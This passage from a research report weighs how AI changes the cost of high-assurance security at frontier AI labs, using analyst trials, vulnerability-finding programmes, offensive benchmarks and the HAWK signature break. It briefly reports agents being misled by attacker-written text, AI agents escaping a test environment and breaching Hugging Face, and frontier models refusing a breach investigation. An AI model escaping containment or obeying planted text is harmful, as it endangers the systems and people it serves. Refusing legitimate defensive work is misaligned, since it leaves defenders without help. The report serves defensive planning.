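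### Trials with analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial, which Microsoft ran on its own product. Each of 167 professional analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved.

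Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. But 83 percent of that gain depends on analysts skipping the emails that the agent marks as harmless, as they normally would with this product. Participants in the trial reviewed those emails, and Bono calculated what would have happened if they hadn't. Over the whole queue, analysts with the agent were only 11 percent faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

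The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on Bono's sample. The gain falls to about threefold if a fifth of the reported emails are malicious, the agent catches 80 percent of those, and a fifth of its warnings are false. Of every 1,000 reported emails, analysts would then review 200 and never see 40 malicious ones. Unaided analysts would miss about as many, since the control group failed to spot 21 percent of malicious emails.

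Most companies would probably accept that exchange. A frontier lab has more reason to hesitate, because a state agency could buy the same product and adjust an email until the agent marked it as harmless. Asking analysts to double-check the agent would help less than one might expect, because participants who saw its verdicts missed 46 percent of the malicious emails it had wrongly marked as harmless, while the control group missed 17 percent.

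The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two cloud security alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Those with the product finished 45 percent faster on one alert and 61 percent faster on the other. Dropzone supported the project, but the alliance did the analysis and says the company had no influence on it. The published accuracy figures conflict. The alliance's press release gives improvements of 22 and 29 percent, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) quotes scores of 97 against 86 percent and 85 against 81 percent, which are improvements of 13 and 5 percent.

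Earlier Microsoft trials found smaller time savings. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, tested an AI assistant on four tasks, including summarizing an incident and analyzing a suspicious script. Microsoft (2024) reported that security professionals using the assistant finished 22 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found larger gains among people who manage company computers and accounts, especially on complex tasks.

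All of these trials tested products for companies that sell them or support the research, and participants did short exercises rather than months of real work. Banstola and colleagues instead built their own AI assistant, which experienced analysts used on live alerts for four months. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time per alert, and analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90 percent of cases. But the study had no control group, use was voluntary, and the time estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took without AI.

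| Study | Participants | Time saved | Accuracy | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | 11% over the whole queue, not significant | Worse at catching the agent's missed threats | Microsoft product |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | 45% and 61% faster | Higher, but published figures differ | Dropzone support |
| Microsoft | Security professionals | 22% faster | 7% higher | Microsoft product |
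| Bono and Xu | IT administrators | About 30% | About 35% higher | Microsoft product |
| Banstola and colleagues | Heaviest users at one university | 30–50%, estimated | Not measured | Researchers' own tool |

A saving of 20 to 60 percent on individual tasks seems plausible, but payroll may not fall by as much. RAND's benchmark calls for qualified staff at all times, and a week has 168 hours, so filling one seat takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If AI halves the work of a team that fills only one seat, the lab still has to employ the whole team. A large team could shrink, or use the time to investigate alerts it would otherwise ignore.

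False alarms reduce the savings too. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 security incidents. The agent caught 97.1 percent of the real attacks, compared with the 85 to 90 percent that the paper describes as typical of human analysts, but it also flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases as attacks. More than half of the test cases were real attacks, a much higher share than normal. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, the agent would pass on about 97 attacks and 2,600 false alarms. It would still spare analysts almost three-quarters of the queue, but they would have to review about 27 false alarms for every attack.

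### The AI Cyber Challenge

Finding and fixing software flaws is a larger job than triage, and AI has improved at it quickly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system had to work without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

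The systems earned points for demonstrating a flaw with an input that triggered it, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. They could also judge whether other tools' warnings were correct and combine related findings into one report. Faster answers earned more points, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones because wrong reports waste developers' time.

The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

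DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful demonstration, patch, judgment or combined report as a task. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates what a single buyer would spend, because the teams duplicated one another's work, but it leaves out the cost of two years of engineering. Two leading teams' systems also failed partway through, probably in part because one program took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing.

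Zhang and colleagues also measured the work needed to check patches. They gave the flaws to two simpler AI tools and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts found that 38 percent of one tool's passing patches and 46 percent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did. The two best finalists did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong.

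The models cost $120 for one tool and $222 for the other, while the experts took a person-week to check each tool's patches. If we assume, for illustration, that an expert costs $5,000 a week, review cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much as the AI. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the work of review doesn't fall in proportion. Even if only 4 percent of patches are wrong, someone has to read all of them to find the bad ones, unless the lab is willing to leave some unread.

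The technology also worked outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and that DARPA had paid them $830,000 for these discoveries. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the third-place team, said AI could do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. But Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient. Others couldn't get permission to use the system, so security procedures again delayed an improvement in security.

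### Project Glasswing

The largest public deployment began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The project gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to look for flaws in important software. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The project then added about 150 more organizations.

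Partners mostly keep the flaws in their own products private, so outsiders can follow only Anthropic's separate work on open-source software. The May figures in the table come from that progress report and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
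| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers, the often unpaid developers who look after open-source programs, have become more likely to patch a reported flaw, but the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. This is probably an overestimate, because some reports will turn out not to need a patch and Anthropic may not know about every fix.

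Even reporting flaws to maintainers is slow. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to check findings, and by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In May it reported that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

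The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the flaws they reviewed. This rate includes flaws that someone else had already reported and ones that maintainers may never fix, such as a bug in code that users can't normally reach. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

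VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, considers the whole project disappointing. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, well below the 629 on the dashboard, and compared them with all 37,966 candidates. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of the criticism but argues that part of it misreads Anthropic's figures. Most candidates have never reached a maintainer, so the lack of a fix is weak evidence about whether they are real. But finding a flaw does not make it any safer while it waits for review, and VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, so Anthropic had paid to find many flaws that other people also found.

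Other programs are smaller or have published less. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, after researchers reviewed each one. OpenAI said the same month that its Aardvark agent had found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software, had fixed 400 flaws through its Lightwell project by October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

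### Where the savings go

Organizations patch their own code much faster. Companies using Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A frontier lab would have the same advantage with software it wrote, and it could use its best models before anyone else had them. For programs such as Linux, it would still have to depend on outside maintainers or maintain its own patched copies.

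More patches also create work for the people who install them. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. If suppliers release five times as many patches, a lab following the draft level 5 standard has to test and sign code more often or install patches in larger batches. Larger batches leave known flaws open for longer.

Claude Security requires a person to approve every fix before it goes into use, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic has also started a fund with $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software, including by patching it. TNW (2026) describes the fund as aimed at "the real bottleneck", but the credits pay for more AI, while maintainers are mainly short of time.

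Security teams also have to protect the AI agents themselves. An agent that reads emails and logs will sometimes read text that an attacker wrote to mislead it, and it often has access to sensitive systems. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant on a machine inside the university so that no internal data left the network, and they gave it only tools that could look things up. A mistake could waste an investigation but couldn't damage anything. Limiting the tools also meant giving up any savings from letting AI respond to attacks. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute research paper, warns that attackers could manipulate automated responses into disrupting a company's own operations. For instance, an attacker might fake signs of infection on a lab's training servers so that an agent disconnects them.

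A high-assurance lab would probably treat a powerful security agent like an employee with privileged access, limiting its permissions, recording its actions and having someone review them. The more work the lab delegates to agents, the more of this supervision it needs. None of the time savings reported in the trials account for this overhead.

### What breach-cost surveys can't show

Surveys often suggest much larger benefits than the experiments do. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covered 600 breached organizations. Those that used AI and automation extensively in security reported average breach costs $1.9 million lower than those that used none, and they identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner.

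The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because nobody assigned the tools at random. A company that can afford advanced AI probably also has more staff, better backups and newer computers, all of which make breaches cheaper. IBM also sells security services that use AI.

Better detection can lower the average reported cost per breach without saving any money. Suppose two companies each suffer one breach that costs $5 million and another that costs $1 million, and only the company with AI notices the smaller one. Its average is $3 million, compared with $5 million at the other company, though both lost the same amount. The survey also leaves out organizations that avoided a breach, and breach costs don't include annual security spending. The trials are narrower, but they measure how AI changes the labor a task needs.

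### How much of the budget AI can reach

Triage and dealing with software flaws take up only part of a high-assurance budget. The US government's accounts of its spending on classified security in fiscal 2017 have weaknesses, but they give a rough idea of the proportions.

| Category | Share of spending | How far AI replaces labor |
|---|---|---|
| Classified computer systems | 36% | Substantially in triage and finding flaws, little in buying and installing equipment |
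| Management, oversight and planning | 30% | Some drafting and evidence gathering |
| Physical security | 14% | Hardly at all |
| Personnel security | 12% | Hardly at all |
| Training, classification and declassification | 7% | Some document work |

Guarding buildings and vetting staff account for 26 percent. AI can watch camera feeds or summarize an applicant's records, but guards still have to stop intruders and investigators have to interview people who know the applicant. Supply-chain checks have no category of their own. AI can scan a supplier's source code, but someone still has to inspect the equipment and find out who handled it.

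The accounts don't show how much of the spending on computer systems was for labor that AI could help with. If it was half, cutting the cost of that labor by 30 to 50 percent would reduce the whole budget by about 5 to 9 percent. Cutting the cost of management, oversight and planning by a quarter would save about another 7 percent of the budget, but the trials don't cover that work. Even if AI eliminated all spending on computer systems, 64 percent of the budget would remain.

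The share would be even smaller for a lab building its first level 5 site, because construction and hardware would make up most of the cost. Nevo puts that cost at tens of billions of dollars for a full-scale data center. A security operations team of 200 people at an illustrative $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. Halving the team would save $250 million over that period, just over 1 percent of a $20 billion project.

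## Measurements of attackers: is the required effort rising?

Better attackers could cancel any savings on individual controls by forcing labs to add more of them. At the illustrative 20 percent learning rate, savings would offset growth in security requirements of only about 11.8 percent a year, and AI's measured hacking ability has grown far faster. But hacking tests don't measure how much security a lab needs, and the behavior of real attackers has changed much less than the test scores.

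### AI in offensive tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on self-contained hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends.

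Lyptus Research, a separate group, measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time. The Decoder reported the results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
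| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

These figures are rough. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the best models properly. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A well-funded attacker would have no such limit. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

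Analysts disagree about whether the spring of 2026 brought a jump in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. In testimony to Congress on behalf of an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, Meserole (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026) argues that the new models were roughly where forecasters had expected. Part of the evidence is a software engineering benchmark on which the leading models scored 80 percent and Mythos Preview scored 93, compared with a forecast of 87 for early 2026. Even if Meserole is right, capabilities rose quickly, because the expected trend was already steep.

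AISI's cyber ranges are closer to real operations. Each is a simulated company network in which the model starts with a foothold and must complete a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. But nobody defends these networks, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

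Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs its tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. On tests of evading detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. A level 4 or 5 lab would rely heavily on hardening and detection, so its defenses would be strongest where the models have improved least.

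### The price of an attempt

AI also makes attack attempts cheaper. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, while other developers release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of closed models with the cost of open-weight models that reached a similar level a few months later.

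| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 5 months |
| Tasks that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 4 months |
| One attempt at the 32-step range | Claude Opus 4.5, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | Under 7 months |

The price of similar performance fell by a factor of about 2 to 45 in roughly half a year. Much of the difference comes from changing supplier, since Opus 4.6 cost as much per range attempt as Opus 4.5. An attempt also may not succeed. GLM-5.2, at $46 per attempt, typically stalled about a third of the way through the range.

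A finished exploit, a working way to take advantage of a flaw, costs more. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. That is within the budget of RAND's level 1 attacker, an amateur, though few amateurs could have made such exploits themselves.

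Cheaper attempts matter most if AI is the attacker's main expense. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a 45-fold fall in the cost of an attempt requires the defender to make each attempt about 45 times less likely to succeed. But if an attacker spends $10,000 on preparation and access and only $85 on AI, halving the price of the AI lowers the total by less than 1 percent. Preparation and access would probably also make up most of the cost of attacking an isolated, guarded data center.

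### The open-weight lag

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block suspicious requests and ban attackers. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses these powers permanently. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long defenders have before attackers can use the same abilities without supervision.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's estimate, based on slightly older models, is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. The lag may be longer for the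 most dangerous skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a test of 41 difficult exploitation tasks on which Kimi K3, another open-weight model, never achieved the most severe result. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Six months is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to rebuild a lab's defenses, since accreditation and building isolated facilities often take longer. A lab therefore has to design its buildings and networks for attackers whose tools don't exist yet, and can use the six-month lag mainly to find and patch flaws.

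Defenders also need access to the best models while the lag lasts. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations and expected rivals to take 6 to 18 months to match it. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that progress in open-weight models defeats the purpose of such restrictions. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its systems, US frontier models refused its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

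A frontier lab has an advantage over other defenders because it can use its own models before releasing them. It would lose that advantage to any attacker who stole the weights.

### Time to exploit

If attackers are getting faster, the time to exploit should be falling. The longest series of measurements comes from Google and its security company Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the first and last values, and *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives the values for the years between.

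| Period | Average days from patch to first known exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

Google counts from the release of a patch, so the number of days is negative when exploitation comes first. A few extreme cases can make the average negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is −7 days, although defenders had time to patch nine of the ten. Most of the fall happened before 2024, so the AI models of 2025 and 2026 can't have caused most of it.

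Other measures have fallen less. VulnCheck, a security company, measures the median time to exploitation from a flaw's publication. It fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) uses the date when a flaw joins the US government's list of known exploited flaws, and its median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The three series can't be combined, but all show attackers becoming faster.

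Attackers don't seem to be using many more flaws that defenders don't know about. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that among flaws newly found to be exploited, the share that attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025. It then fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026). Google counted 100 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trend toward stabilization. These counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and the best attackers are the most likely to go unnoticed.

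VulnCheck found evidence of first-time exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026, an annual pace about 12 percent higher. AISI's time horizons grew several-fold over roughly the same period, so real exploitation has so far grown much more slowly than test scores. The gap could close, since attackers may need time to adopt new tools.

Defenders have also become slower. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the critical flaws on the US government's list in 2025, down from 38 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. In the same Verizon data, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent. Verizon suggested that attackers' use of AI might be part of the reason, but slower patching would also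 raise that share.

### Intrusions run by AI

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known AI-run intrusion, a spying campaign in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of operations, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, which targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Automation saved the attackers a great deal of labor, but most of their targets apparently kept them out.

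In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no human attacker involved. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach. RAND's levels describe only human attackers, but a lab aiming for level 5 may therefore have to contain its own models as well as keep spies out.

Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and that relatively unskilled criminals have sold AI-written ransomware. Even so, *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

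### HAWK: two years of review and 60 hours of AI

HAWK was a proposed standard for digital signatures, which prove who issued a file and that nobody has changed it. The draft level 5 standard uses signatures to control which code may run near a model's weights. Attackers with quantum computers could eventually forge most of today's signatures, so NIST has been running a public competition for replacements. HAWK's designers published it in 2022, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round because it was fast and relatively simple to implement, but asked researchers to keep testing its mathematical assumptions.

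The first serious alarm, in June, was false. Four researchers suggested in a paper that HAWK might be fundamentally broken, though they said they hadn't yet checked some of their assumptions by experiment. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the attack with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a very small version of the problem and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. One of the assumptions was wrong, and the attack would not scale up as the four researchers had proposed.

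By then Anthropic had a different attack, which did work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company set several Mythos Preview agents to work on HAWK. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the agents organize their work. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

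Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit lost halves an attacker's work. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovering a key of this size takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the original protection. But larger keys would largely remove HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, admitted that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuing efficiency, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*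 (2026).

HAWK is an unusually clear example of the difference between a fixed requirement and constant protection. A company using the original keys would have had the same overhead after July 28 as before, but less security. To get the level of security it had believed it had, it would have needed keys twice as large.

The case also weakens the assurance that comes from years of review, because an unbroken record is only as reassuring as the effort people have put into breaking the system. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that the attack uses well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than before. Green thinks that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind this type of cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. When a thorough search suddenly takes much less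 effort, a clean record from earlier years becomes somewhat weaker evidence of security. This is a problem for accreditation, since an official who grants a three-year authorization assumes that the evidence will last about that long.

Ducas gives reasons not to read too much into the result. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of the earlier attacks, thought only one modest step was missing. Ordinary review might therefore have caught the flaw before NIST chose a standard, which is the competition's purpose. The other researchers were less comfortable. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the mistaken June paper with three others, wrote that AI had outpaced his group twice, first by helping to refute their attack and then by finding one that worked.

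Anthropic's other main result shows that heavy scrutiny can still provide strong assurance. Mythos Preview also attacked AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, which researchers have studied intensively since before it became a standard in 2001. In about a week, and for another $100,000, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical and doesn't affect the full cipher.

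The same technology makes assurance cheaper for designers. Before submitting its design, a team could spend $100,000 on a search like Anthropic's, much less than the cost of replacing a signature system already in use. The human work of checking results is harder to reduce. Anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result.

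### How defenders can respond

Defenders can often use a new tool first. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers before it told the public, and Project Glasswing gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that frontier models have so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had discovered with AI. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws overall was similar, at 1.4 percent, so the result doesn't show that finding a flaw with AI makes it less likely to be exploited. The main obstacle for defenders is that they have to install fixes, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before users have installed it.

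A program also has a finite number of flaws. Saarinen points out that AI can't find bugs that don't exist, so each correct fix leaves attackers with fewer to find. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this helps only if programmers add new flaws more slowly than AI removes old ones. That is harder to ensure for a lab's constantly changing research code than for a small, stable program.

Exploit prices suggest that hardening raises attackers' costs. In 2019 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered at most $3 million for a way to break into a phone. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone, TechCrunch reported. These are advertised offers rather than sales, and more or richer customers could also have pushed them up. Charrier and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on prices. In 2025, several attacks on phones had to combine three or more flaws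 to get through the layers of protection, and browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take the lower browser share as a sign that browser hardening works, though attackers may also have become better at hiding.

Attackers responded partly by choosing easier targets. Business software and equipment accounted for 48 percent of zero-days in 2025, a record, and about half of these were in security and networking products. A lab that adds such products to protect itself may also give attackers another way in.

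Many attackers still rely on old weaknesses. In the first half of 2026, 30 percent of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited had been public for more than a year, and 11 percent for more than four. Phone calls that trick employees were the second most common way into organizations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 11 percent. A lab can stop much of this without new kinds of controls, by patching promptly and following its existing procedures. An intelligence service that wants one particular model's weights is less likely than other attackers to give up when the old weaknesses are gone.

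### Why a test score isn't a budget

None of these measurements shows how much a year of progress by attackers weakens each defense, which we would need to know to forecast overhead. In the earlier example from Lohn's model, a rise in each defense's failure rate from 43 to 60 percent meant that a lab needed 17 defenses instead of 10, far more than a year's savings could pay for. If a year of AI progress raised the failure rate only to 45 percent, the lab would need 11, and savings at the illustrative rate of learning could just about cover the increase. A sixfold increase in AISI's time horizon is compatible with either outcome.

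The answer will also differ between defenses. AI that finds software flaws faster may greatly weaken a firewall but does nothing to a locked door or an encrypted disk with a strong key. Some countermeasures are cheap, such as larger keys, which mostly use more computing and storage. A shorter time to exploit might require a lab to automate how it tests and signs patches, which is expensive at first but should cost less per patch afterward. Other countermeasures, such as more guards or longer background checks, cost about as much each time a lab adds them.

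Scores can also give little warning that models are close to beating the strongest defenses. A model that can almost solve Irregular's hardest challenges scores zero on them, the same as a model that is nowhere near solving them. If a lab waited for the first successes before strengthening its defenses, the work could take longer than the six or seven months before open-weight models catch up.

Progress in AI probably raises the requirement most at the lower security levels. A top intelligence service could already assign 1,000 specialists to a single operation, so AI helps it less than it helps a small criminal group. The attack on HAWK was carried out by one researcher from outside the specialty, with a tenth of the $1 million that RAND assumes for a level 3 attacker, though the researcher also had a model that the public couldn't use. A lab that chose level 3 because only states had the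 skills to defeat it may soon need some level 4 measures, even if the cost of every level 3 control has fallen.

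## Expert estimates: top-level security for frontier AI labs

No frontier AI lab is publicly known to have operated at level 5, so nobody has measured the overhead of doing so. Specialists have instead interviewed security experts, drafted designs and studied industries that already have strict security rules. They explain in some detail where the overhead would come from, but they give few numbers, most of them guesses.

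### What level 5 would demand

RAND's 2024 benchmark for level 5 includes every measure from the lower levels and adds much stricter isolation. Unless a model is serving customers, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the site unsupervised, guards routinely inspect devices, and engineers disable most communication in the hardware itself. The lab develops its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers.

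Several of these rules slow things down. Lost encryption keys can't be recovered, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. If a critical fault hits the isolated network, engineers can't plug in an outside device to diagnose it. The model also has to take the same time over every request, because differences in timing can leak information. Easy requests therefore presumably take as long as hard ones.

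RAND left out measures that would require new research, but level 5 was still impossible in 2024 because engineers had not yet developed several of the parts, some of which are further along than others.

| What RAND called for | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing to protect weights in use | On sale, but Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks |
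| A sealed device that runs a model without revealing its weights | Thiergart and colleagues still list some of the necessary chip features as gaps |
| A fully isolated site for frontier models | Nevo knows of no facility that can both fully use such models and defend them against top state operations |
| Formal verification of key hardware | AI agents have produced proofs about a processor design, but not about a commercial AI chip |
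| A constant search for unknown software flaws | Much cheaper with AI, for attackers as well as labs |

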